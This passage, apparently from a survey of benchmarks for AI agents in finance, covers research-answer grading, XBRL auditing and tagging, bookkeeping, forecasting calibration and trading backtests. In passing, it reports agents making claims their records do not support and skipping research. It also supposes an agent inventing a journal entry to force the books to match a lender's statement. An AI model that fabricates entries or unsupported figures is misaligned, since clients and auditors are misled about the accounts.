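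A score can also be wrong because the rubric is wrong, even if the judge applies it correctly. One of Vals AI's sample questions asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay a rebate to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. The agent answered that Centene owed none for the company as a whole but did owe rebates on particular plans, and it cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary paid to customers in Missouri in 2025. It scored 60 because the rubric required a statement that Centene owed no rebate in either year, although the agent's answer looks more accurate. Similarly, the expected answer to an open-ended query may depend on a choice that could reasonably go either way. For a *FrontierFinance* query about Booking, Expedia, Airbnb and "other top" online travel agencies, the expected others are Trip.com and MakeMyTrip, on the basis of a $10 billion market value that the query never mentions.

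The opposite problem is a false statement that no criterion covers. *AgenticFinBench* addresses it by extracting the factual claims from each response and checking them against the agent's record and outside sources. On the rubric alone, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a harness called Pi ranked first, but 41.7% of its responses contained at least one claim that its record didn't support and outside evidence contradicted. Deductions for factual errors lowered its score by 7.6 points and dropped it to fourth. Where these deductions reversed the order of two answers, experts preferred the new order 66% of the time and the old one 20%. This is good evidence that rubric scores need a separate fact check.

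### The same model in different harnesses

*FrontierFinance* ran three models in two harnesses. One had only the model's built-in web search, and the other was a slightly modified version of Vals AI's harness, with its six tools.

| Model | Web search only | Vals AI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.5 came last of the three with web search alone, ten points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was 13 points ahead with the better tools. Gemini's score did not improve with them, perhaps because it did less with the tools. Its total output per query was less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's.

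In *AgenticFinBench*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 71.3 and 88.8 in four harnesses. Its lowest score was in WorkBuddy, and its scores in the other three were within three points of each other. When Zhou and colleagues compared three models in three of the better harnesses, the choice of harness explained 2.4% of the variation in quality on a given question and the choice of model 3.7%. But the harness explained 28.6% of the variation in how often agents made true claims that nothing in their record supported, compared with 8.8% for the model.

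Claude Opus 5.5 received similar quality scores in two harnesses, although it skipped research far more often in one of them. It answered 56.5% of the requests without using any tools in the first harness and scored 83.1, while in the second it answered only 5.7% that way and scored 84.9. If an agent can score that well while often skipping the research, a high score is weak evidence of its ability to do research. This matters to clients because they can check a figure that comes with a source but have to take a remembered one on trust.

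### Benchmark makers with products to sell

Samaya sells the system that leads *FrontierFinance*. Its researchers created more than 4,500 queries, released 220 and kept about 4,300 for internal development, so the company has thousands of similar practice questions that its competitors lack. Its system also uses the company's own models and data index, so its 6.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5 can't be credited to the harness alone. However, Samaya has published the grading code and criteria along with the 220 queries, so others can check the scores.

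Researchers at ByteDance built *FinSearchComp*, and the company's own product, DouBao, ranked first on the Greater China questions. Other Chinese products also did well on those questions, so local data and language probably explain part of the result. But a company that writes the questions also decides which sources and definitions count as standard.

Rogo, the company behind *BigFinanceBench*, sells a research agent but does not rank it. However, a question qualified for the test only if Rogo's agent and at least one leading system from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had failed it. This makes scores lower than they would be on a typical sample of analysts' questions, and may lower them more for the models used in screening. Vals AI ranks no system of its own, but it licenses 450 private questions similar to those in its own test, and a developer that buys the licence can practise on them.

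### Judgement, choice of question and continuing coverage

Most of these benchmarks do not test whether an investment thesis, the argument for buying or selling a share, turned out to be right. *FrontierFinance* excludes queries about future events. *BigFinanceBench* includes only questions on which any expert using a legitimate method would reach the same figure, which rules out most of what analysts argue about. AllMind describes a benchmark that compares complete research reports. Professional reports scored 2.84 on its four-point quality scale and the best agent's scored 2.31, but a well-made report can still recommend the wrong share. *Herculean* is an exception because it also computes what its agents' ratings would have earned.

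The agents also never have to decide what to investigate. An analyst looking at Intel in 2025 might have concluded that past notebook sales mattered less than whether its factories could win outside customers. An agent that focused on the factories would lose most of the points on the revenue question, and no benchmark here gives credit for suggesting a better question.

Analysts follow the same companies for years. *FrontierFinance* has 27 queries on monitoring, such as how the AI strategies of Alphabet and Microsoft diverged over eight quarters, but the agent answers each one only once, in retrospect. To test continuing coverage, a benchmark would need to question the same agent after every quarterly report and check whether it noticed what had changed and corrected the parts of its earlier analysis that were no longer correct.

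## Checking and preparing regulatory disclosures

Analysts usually start from a company's published figures, which accountants produce and auditors check. Much of this accounting and auditing work involves questions with exact answers, such as whether a list of assets adds up to the stated total, but agents still get a large share of them wrong.

### How a tagged filing works

The financial statements in a 10-K include a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on one date), an income statement (revenue, costs and profit over the year) and a cash flow statement (cash received and paid). American companies file them in Inline XBRL, a version of the eXtensible Business Reporting Language. The filing looks like an ordinary web page, but its figures have hidden tags that programs can read.

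In XBRL, a tagged figure is called a fact. If a company reports total assets of $500 million at the end of 2025, the fact consists of the value, the unit (US dollars), a concept and a context. The concept, "Assets", comes from the US-GAAP taxonomy, a standard dictionary of more than 17,000 items based on American accounting rules. The context identifies the company, the date or period and, if needed, the part of the business. One division's assets and the whole company's can therefore share a concept and differ only in context.

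*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filing as six linked documents. One contains the facts and another defines the types of data. The other four hold the labels that people read, the order of items on the page, the relationships between concepts, and the calculation links. A calculation link connects an item to a total and gives the item a weight of +1 if it is added or −1 if it is subtracted. A program can use these links to check the total.

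### One audit by hand

A hypothetical company reports total assets of 500 (in millions of dollars) at the end of 2025. The calculation links lead to two components, current assets of 320 and non-current assets of 170, which add up to only 490. The 170 is itself calculated, as property that cost 200 minus 30 of accumulated depreciation, the value the property has lost through age and use. A year earlier, total assets were 470, with current assets of 300 and non-current assets of 170.

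The auditor, or the agent, has to give both the reported total and the total calculated from the links. The table shows the correct answer and four ways to get it wrong.

| Mistake | Reported total | Calculated total | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 490 | Reported total is 10 too high |
| Wrong fact: takes one division's assets as the total | 210 | 490 | Reported total is 280 too low |
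| Wrong period: uses the figures for 2024 | 470 | 470 | No discrepancy |
| Wrong sign: adds the depreciation | 500 | 550 | Reported total is 50 too low |
| Wrong sum: slips when adding 320 and 170 | 500 | 480 | Reported total is 20 too high |

Using the wrong period is especially dangerous here because it hides the discrepancy, while the other mistakes leave a mismatch that someone can investigate. *FinAuditing* has a task of this kind, and its grader checks the answer's format, then the reported value, then the calculated value. It would classify the wrong fact and the wrong period as extraction errors, and the wrong sign and the wrong sum as calculation errors.

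*FinAuditing* treats the calculated figure as the correct one, but it may not be what the company should have reported. The total of 500 might be right, and the company might have left an asset of 10 out of the links. An auditor would have to check the company's own records to find out.

### Real errors from real filings

XBRL US, a standards organization, publishes the results of automated checks on company filings. For *FinAuditing*, Wang and colleagues collected 4,545 error messages from these checks, covering 372 companies between 2020 and 2024. They kept the nine most common error types, which account for 60% of the messages, and turned them into three tasks. Questions come with an average of 34,000 tokens (word fragments) of material.

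| Task | Questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| List the concepts that the company used wrongly | 330 | DeepSeek-V3 had a correct answer among its first 20 in 12.4% of cases |
| Name the type of error linking two given concepts | 440 | GPT-4o was right in 91.8% of cases |
| Give the reported and calculated values | 332 | Fin-o1-14B was right in 13.9% of cases |

These models are now old, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the scores. In the first task, the model has to find the error itself, whereas in the second it is given the two concepts involved and only has to choose among three types of error. The score of 91.8% is therefore poor evidence that a model could audit a filing.

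The low scores on the third task are partly due to the test conditions. Models could write no more than 512 tokens, which leaves little room for a long calculation, and most of Fin-o1-14B's failures were answers in the wrong format. Newer agents with tools do better, but when Peng and colleagues tested them on 67 such cases, the best got only 54.73% right. Most failures were calculation errors.

### Why exact answers are still hard to get

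The arithmetic in these tasks is easy for a computer, but deciding which sum applies is harder, particularly when some of the items are not shown.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) asked models whether the numbers in simplified financial statements from 43 large American companies were consistent. The models were given the 43 clean statements and 62 altered ones, each altered by changing a single figure by 0.5% to 20% (in a few cases possibly more). Of 14 complete model runs, nine flagged at least 95% of the clean statements as wrong, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all 43.

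Panda examined 41 false alarms from an older model, GPT-4.1, and found that the arithmetic was usually right. For Cisco, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the reported current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in current assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it included a checklist of simple sums and did not warn that items might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not compare the models on it, so the false alarm rates apply only to the original prompt.

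Fixed rules don't solve the problem either. Panda's rule-based checker tested 15 relationships that always hold in the clean data. It raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors in the full benchmark. When he extended it to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

Claude Sonnet 4 initially caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. But some of the errors were easy to spot. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out among whole numbers. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model caught 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. The test included only 43 clean statements, however, so the absence of false alarms is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 8.2%. If two in every 100 real filings had such an error, a checker with that rate would catch about 1.6 errors and raise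 about eight false alarms per 100 filings. A larger sample of clean filings would be needed to rule this out.

Models can also have trouble knowing which formula to use. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, which tests the calculation of financial indicators from long statements, reports that even strong models do much worse without a formula in the prompt. Even a question with one exact answer can require accounting knowledge that isn't in the documents.

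### Choosing a tag among thousands

Someone at the company has to choose a filing's tags before anyone can check them. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests this task on 142 annual reports. It uses all 17,688 concepts in the taxonomy, while earlier tests used only 139 or about 2,800.

The researchers split the job into two steps. First, a model finds the figures in a passage or table and labels each one by type, such as an amount of money or a percentage. Then a search program picks 200 candidate concepts with similar meanings, and the model chooses one. DeepSeek-V3 found 84% of the figures in the first step, although many of its answers were wrong (its precision was 59%). In the second step, it chose the right concept only 18.9% of the time, the best result of any model tested.

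The search program caused some of these failures, since its 200 candidates included the right concept only about a third of the time. It did much worse for figures in tables, where a row label such as "Other" may mean little without the headings above it. But even with the right concept always among the candidates, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose only to 21.4%. Many concepts are close in meaning. For example, the taxonomy has one for cash and another for cash plus cash equivalents, which are investments a company can quickly turn into cash. Choosing the wrong one can mislead a program that compares companies, even if the printed number is correct.

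The answer key comes from the companies' own tags, which *FinAuditing* shows are sometimes wrong. Human reviewers checked a varied sample of 1,949 passages and tables in *FinTagging*, but not all 261,457 figures. As in *FinAuditing*, the models tested are from an earlier generation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current agent with a good search tool would do.

Tagging is also only part of preparing a disclosure. *FinReporting* presents an agent workflow that collects filings from different countries, extracts their figures and maps them to a common set of items. This addresses differences in accounting categories and file formats, but it starts from reports that companies have already written. None of the benchmarks in this section tests whether an agent can draft a new risk disclosure or complete the reports on capital and lending that banks send to their regulators, and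 success at tagging or checking totals is not evidence that it could.

### Closing the books month after month

The figures in a filing come from the company's books, its record of every transaction. At the end of each month, accountants close the books by recording anything missing, comparing the balances with bank statements and other evidence, and correcting the differences. The closing balances become the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake carries over.

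Suppose a company repays $4,000 of a $400,000 loan every month, and an agent records each repayment as an expense instead of a reduction in the loan. After one month, the books show a debt of $400,000 when the company owes $396,000, an error of 1%. After twelve months, the company owes $352,000 but the books still show $400,000, which is 13.6% too high. The agent could make things worse by inventing an entry to make the books match the lender's statement, because the loan balance would then look right while another account was wrong.

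AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose released in 2025, tested models on a year of real records from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their work with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

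If each month had added another 1% in the same direction, the gap after a year would have been about 12.7%, so the later months were probably worse than the first. This fits Public Accountant's description of the failures, in which models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, struggled to undo the mistakes, and eventually stopped trying to correct the books. A test of only the first month would have missed nearly all of this. However, the evidence comes from one company and from 2025 models.

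Newer models still have trouble with a single month of accounting. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. The evaluation company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software. Agents have to find an average of 7.5 relevant files per task, and the designers planted contradictions among the documents. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. It did worst on supporting schedules and accruals (costs that a company has incurred but not yet paid), where it met 51.0%.

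Partial credit is less useful in bookkeeping than in research, because one wrong entry can leave the accounts wrong. On *APEX-Accounting*, Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5% of the tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any model. No model completed more than 2.6% correctly in all eight. The benchmark shows each company at a single month-end, so it can't measure whether newer agents have become better at stopping errors from accumulating.

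Benchek and colleagues found that most of the failures they examined in the three best models were reasoning failures. A harness designed for accounting improved scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes one pattern in which a model correctly identifies a discrepancy, then omits it from the final journal entry (the record of which accounts a transaction changes) or contradicts it there.

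*FinBalance* (2026) tests this kind of consistency. A model receives invoices, bills, contracts and opening balances, mixed with irrelevant documents, and has to produce the journal entries and the final balance sheet. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the balance sheets that models produce often differ substantially from those calculated from their own entries. Ordinary accounting software can calculate a balance sheet from the entries without this error, so there is little reason to use a language model for that step.

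*FinBalance* can grade the answers automatically only because its designers fixed the accounting policies and tax assumptions in advance. In a real company, accountants have to make some of those choices themselves. They might decide how many years a machine will last, which determines how much depreciation to record each year.

### Errors that leave the totals intact

*FinAuditing* is built from real filing errors, and anyone can check its answers against published rules. But automated checks had already found all of these errors, and some are only in the tags, so in those cases the statements that investors read may have been correct. The benchmark is useful for measuring whether a model can apply XBRL rules, but it leaves out errors that those rules don't help find.

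Suppose the hypothetical company's non-current assets were 180, so that its total of 500 added up correctly. If 40 of its current assets were goods that nobody would buy, its assets would still be overstated. If it had left out a lawsuit it was likely to lose, its liabilities would be understated. Every calculation link would hold in both cases, so checking the links would reveal neither problem. Auditors look for such problems by inspecting stock, reading contracts and asking banks and customers to confirm what the company has told them.

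*EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this problem by testing fraud detection on annual reports from EDINET, Japan's equivalent of EDGAR. Companies that correct a report on EDINET have to explain why, so the researchers collected 6,712 amended reports and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick out the ones whose explanations indicated fraud. It picked 668. The researchers read all 668 explanations and judged that fewer than 5% were unrelated to fraud. They then added reports from 700 randomly chosen companies with no known fraud. After removing files that their software could not read properly, they had 1,089 reports.

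The prompt told models that an accountant had verified the report and that the numbers were consistent, so looking for arithmetic errors would not help. Even the best models did only slightly better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the researchers trained on other reports in the set. This weak result doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason badly about fraud. The published report may not contain enough evidence, and the models could not request bank records or question the managers. The labels are also incomplete, because a report with undiscovered fraud is labeled honest.

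Auditors also have to decide whether an error is material, meaning important enough to affect the decisions of someone using the accounts. In the worked audit, the discrepancy of 10 is 2% of total assets, below the 5% that accountants often use as a first rule of thumb. But Panda points out that SEC guidance from 1999 warns against relying on a percentage alone. An error of 10 could be material if correcting it turned a small profit into a loss. *FinVerBench* varies the size of its errors, but the right answer is always that the statement contains an error, so a model never has to judge whether the error is material.

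*AuditBench* combines real financial statements with invented transactions and asks models which accounting standard an error violates. It does not test whether they notice omissions. That would require a company's contracts, invoices and bank records, with at least one obligation missing from its statements. *APEX-Accounting* and *FinBalance* already provide much of this material, but they test bookkeeping. An audit version could ask the agent what is missing, whether the omission is material, and what further evidence it would request before giving an opinion.

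## Forecasting earnings, prices and economic events

A forecast is a stated probability or number that can be checked only once the outcome is known, such as "a 70% chance that the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates in March" or "earnings of $2.10 per share next quarter". A trade commits money, and its result depends partly on a forecast and partly on the price paid, the amount staked and the risk taken.

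### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was a good one, because the event should fail to happen 30% of the time. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts, and usually grade them with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

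Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90% chance, and 60 of them happen. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each event that happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each that didn't, for an average of 0.33. A forecaster who gave every event a 60% chance would average 0.24. Both expected every event to happen and were right equally often, but the first was so overconfident that giving every event a 50% chance would have been better, with an average of 0.25.

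The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Averaging the absolute difference between p and the outcome o would reward exaggeration. For an event with a true probability of 60%, a forecast of 60% would have an expected penalty of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% would have an expected penalty of only 0.40.

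A forecaster is calibrated if events given any particular probability, such as 70%, happen about that often. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If 40% of a set of events happen, always saying 40% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better), but it doesn't show which events are more likely. A forecaster who gives half of the events a 70% chance and the other half 10%, and is calibrated on both, scores 0.15.

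### KalshiBench and overconfidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on yes-or-no events. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. About 40% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Of the five models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227. The others scored between 0.339 and 0.433, with GPT-5.2 last. All five were overconfident: their average confidence was 74% to 82%, but only 64% to 69% of their answers were correct.

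The prompt may explain much of GPT-5.2's poor score. Models had to give a yes-or-no answer, then the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put the probability of "yes" below 50% only once, so it was probably stating confidence in its own answer. A model that answers "no" and writes "90" to mean 90% confidence in "no" gets a penalty of 0.81 when it is right. If GPT-5.2 always meant confidence in its own answer, Nel's published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, roughly level with the base rate. Three other models showed the same mismatch to varying degrees, while Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agreed. The finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate is therefore much less secure, although GPT-5.2 would still be overconfident, since it averaged 80% confidence and got 65% of answers right.

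Models did better in a larger test. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested them on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, with no search tool or background information. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate. But three of the four had training cutoffs after that date, so they may have known some of the outcomes. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

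Neither test is good evidence about finance in particular. KalshiBench has eight questions on finance and four on economics. The later period of the Polymarket test has 14 on finance. Opus 4.1 scored 0.101 on those 14 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.218, but with so few questions, a couple of unexpected outcomes could reverse the two models' order.

### Scheduled figures and one-off events

*FinDeepForecast* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems only on financial and economic questions. Every week for ten weeks from late October 2025, it generated new questions about eight economies and 1,314 listed companies, which the AI systems answered before the outcomes were known. Of the 1,394 questions, 1,019 asked for a figure due for publication, such as a company's earnings or a country's unemployment rate. The other 375 asked whether an event would happen, such as a merger or a change of chief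 executive.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best overall score, at 39.5%. It was right on 78.9% of the events but only 25.2% of the figures. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy on the figures from 6.0% to 19.5%. Overall accuracy rose during the ten weeks, but mainly because the reporting season ended and fewer questions were about figures.

The grading makes these percentages hard to interpret. A forecast of a company's revenue counts as right if it is within 5% of the actual figure, but forecasts of most economic indicators must be within 1%. If unemployment turns out to be 4.0%, a forecast of 4.1% is wrong and earns no more credit than a forecast of 9%. For events, the systems answered only yes or no, so the test can't measure calibration. The main results also include no simple baseline. If three-quarters of the events didn't happen, a system that always said "no" would score 75%, close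 to the best systems' scores.

### Which baseline to use

A baseline is a simple forecast that a system should beat before anyone credits it with skill. The right one depends on the question.

| Question | Baseline | What the baseline predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Will this chief executive leave within a year? | Base rate | The share of chief executives who leave in a typical year |
| What will the exchange rate be next month? | Last value | Today's rate |
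| What will the company earn next quarter? | Analyst consensus | The average of analysts' published forecasts |
| Will the Federal Reserve cut rates? | Market price | The probability implied by the price of a contract on the decision |

Even a very simple baseline can be hard to beat. Economic models have often forecast exchange rates less accurately than the assumption that the rate won't change, a puzzle that dates from 1983 (Izadyar, 2026, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*). Analyst consensus and market prices are usually harder to beat than a base rate because they already reflect other people's research. An investor should use the market price as the baseline where there is one, because a trade has to beat it.

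### Comparisons with experts and markets

On general questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a forecaster who always said 50%. In tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). That last gap is well within what chance could produce, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

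ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions are about data series, including American economic statistics and share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems were strongest on the data series, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in early results. That is encouraging for economic forecasting, although the data questions also cover subjects such as armed conflict.

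The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus tournament uses current human forecasts and also shows little difference, which makes rough parity on general questions more credible.

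Few of these systems beat the market. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, tested whether their forecasts improved on market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is demanding because it uses a newer price than the one ForecastBench provided. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

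Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Others had already singled them out, so testing them separately is fair, and both beat the due-date price in those tests. Dominus also shows how much a score can depend on the price in the prompt. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

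The Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions are an especially hard test. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which the exchange's prices beat professional forecasters. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on decisions from November 2024 onwards and found them equally accurate. The system's explanations cited market trackers as an important source, so its accuracy may have come largely from the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, citing the same newspaper, reports that human superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. The Fed schedules only about eight meetings a year, so that record covers few decisions.

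Forecasts that are less accurate than market prices may still contain information that the prices lack. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier AI forecaster that was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better results than using the prices alone. A test that only ranks forecasters separately would miss this added information.

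### Predicting earnings and returns from text

Two early studies drew wide attention to language models as financial forecasters. In 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang used ChatGPT to classify news headlines as good or bad for a company, and reported that the classifications predicted the company's share returns. In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 anonymized financial statements and reported that it predicted whether earnings would rise or fall better than analysts did. Both models are now obsolete, and later tests have shown that some of the apparent skill in such studies can come from outcomes the model memorized in training.

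*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these tests. In one, removing company names from headlines improved the returns from GPT-3.5's judgements within its training period. The model's knowledge of the companies had apparently harmed its judgements more than any memory of the outcomes had helped them. In another, researchers trained a model for each year using only text available by then. A strategy based on these models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. This implies that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The text seems to contain a useful signal, but an unrestricted backtest can make it look considerably stronger than it is.

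The largest recent comparison with analysts used much smaller models than today's leading ones. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open models management's discussion from 45,964 quarterly filings. In one task, the models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. Their input included the new filing and the analyst consensus, while the analysts had made their forecasts before the filing came out. Even with this advantage, the strongest models had a smaller error than the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time.

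Wang and colleagues also had the models forecast an adjustment to the consensus instead of a new figure. This raised the share of forecasts that fell within the range of analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but made the models' forecasts less accurate.

In the other task, the models scored filings to predict how well the shares would do relative to the market. The researchers measured the rank correlation between these scores and the actual returns, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. The best result was 0.077 on the day the market could first react and 0.057 on the following day. Counting positive and negative words gave at most 0.026 on the first day, so the models extracted more from the text than its tone.

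The first-day result is only partly a forecast. If a company files at 3 p.m., that day's return includes price changes from before anyone could read the filing. The next day's return is closer to what an investor could have earned, but most of the filings may predate the models' training cutoffs. When the researchers removed names and dates, one model's next-day correlation fell from 0.039 to 0.028.

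Models can also respond to the wrong parts of a text. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, wrote artificial earnings announcements and changed one feature at a time. In five of six small models, changing uninformative commentary moved the forecast more than changing whether earnings beat the consensus. The largest model had under eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models, but the same method would work on them.

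### Accurate forecasts that earn nothing

Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and pays $1 if the Federal Reserve cuts rates. A forecaster who gives the cut a 90% chance may be perfectly calibrated, but buying the contract has an expected profit of zero before fees. If the true chance is 95%, the buyer's expected profit is 5 cents. Even then, the forecast doesn't determine how much she should buy, because she loses the full 90 cents one time in twenty, and repeatedly putting all her savings into such contracts would eventually ruin her.

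If investors already expect a company's profit to double, the share price should reflect that, so correctly predicting it gives no reason to buy. A less accurate forecast can also be more useful than a more accurate one. Suppose the consensus forecast is earnings of $2.00 a share, a model forecasts $2.30 and the company reports $2.10. The model's error was twice the consensus's, but it correctly predicted that earnings would beat expectations, which is usually what moves the price.

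Forecasting returns instead of earnings deals with part of this problem, because a return depends on the starting price. Izadyar had GPT-4o judge whether each of 174,820 economic data releases was good or bad for a currency, given the new figure, the previous one and the consensus forecast. A strategy that bought the currencies with the best recent news and sold those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. It worked best when it combined three to five years of releases, so the apparent signal came more from slow trends than from the latest news.

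### Rare events, revisions and costly errors

The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts of rare disasters. If a bank has a 1% chance of failing, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. A large depositor would care about the difference between those forecasts. A test with 300 such questions would include about three failures, far too few to tell whether a forecaster's 1% should have been 2%. Market prices may not be a reliable check either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

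Most of these tests also score a forecast made at one moment, while an analyst has to decide how much to revise a forecast when news arrives. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices implied a much higher chance that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. One favourable example from the company that sells the forecasts is weak evidence of general skill, but it shows the kind of judgement a test could measure. Test designers could ask for a new forecast every day and check whether each change brought it closer to the outcome.

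Some forecasting errors also cost more than others. Suppose a bank earns $2 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $60 on one that defaults. It should lend only if the chance of default is below 2/62, or about 3.2%. Raising a forecast from 3% to 4% reverses the decision but hardly changes the Brier score. Raising a forecast from 40% to 60% can change the score a great deal, but the bank should refuse the loan either way. A lender choosing between two models would learn more from the money each would have made or lost on past applications than from their Brier scores.

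Investors often need conditional forecasts as well, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Such forecasts are hard to grade because only one of the possible conditions comes true, so nobody learns what would have happened under the others.

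## Trading in simulated and live markets

A trading test scores an agent by the money it makes or loses, so its score depends on the test's assumptions about prices and costs as well as on the agent's decisions.

### One trading day in StockBench

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent $100,000 in simulated cash and lets it trade shares in 20 large American companies once a day. The main test is a backtest of 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025.

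Each day, the agent first sees every share's opening price, its holdings and recent trades, and up to five news articles per share from the previous 48 hours. It then picks some shares to study more closely and receives figures such as the company's market value and its price-to-earnings ratio (the share price divided by annual earnings per share). Next, it decides whether to increase, decrease or hold each position, and sets a target in dollars. Finally, a program converts the targets into numbers of shares at the opening price. If the agent tries to spend more than it has, it must revise its orders.

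Suppose the agent wants to buy $10,000 of a stock that opened at $250. The program gives it 40 shares at $250 each, with no trading costs. In a real market, the agent could not see the opening price, read the news and still be sure of buying at that price. It would also pay part of the spread, the gap between the prices at which others will sell and buy. If it paid $250.25 a share, the order would cost $10 more, or 0.1%.

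The best model in StockBench beat buy-and-hold by 2.1 percentage points, a lead that trading costs could cancel. An agent that traded a quarter of its portfolio every day, at a cost of 0.1% of each trade, would pay about 2.1% over the 82 days (82 × 0.25 × 0.1%). If it made trades of the same size once a week, it would pay about 0.4%.

At the end, Chen and colleagues calculate the return, the maximum drawdown and the Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward swings as risk. They put the three measures on a common scale and average them to rank the models.

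### Whether the agents beat buy-and-hold

The buy-and-hold baseline puts equal amounts into all 20 shares on the first day. The table compares it with five of the 13 models, using averages of three runs.

| Strategy | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (standard version) | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
| Buy-and-hold | 0.4% | 15.2% |
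| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

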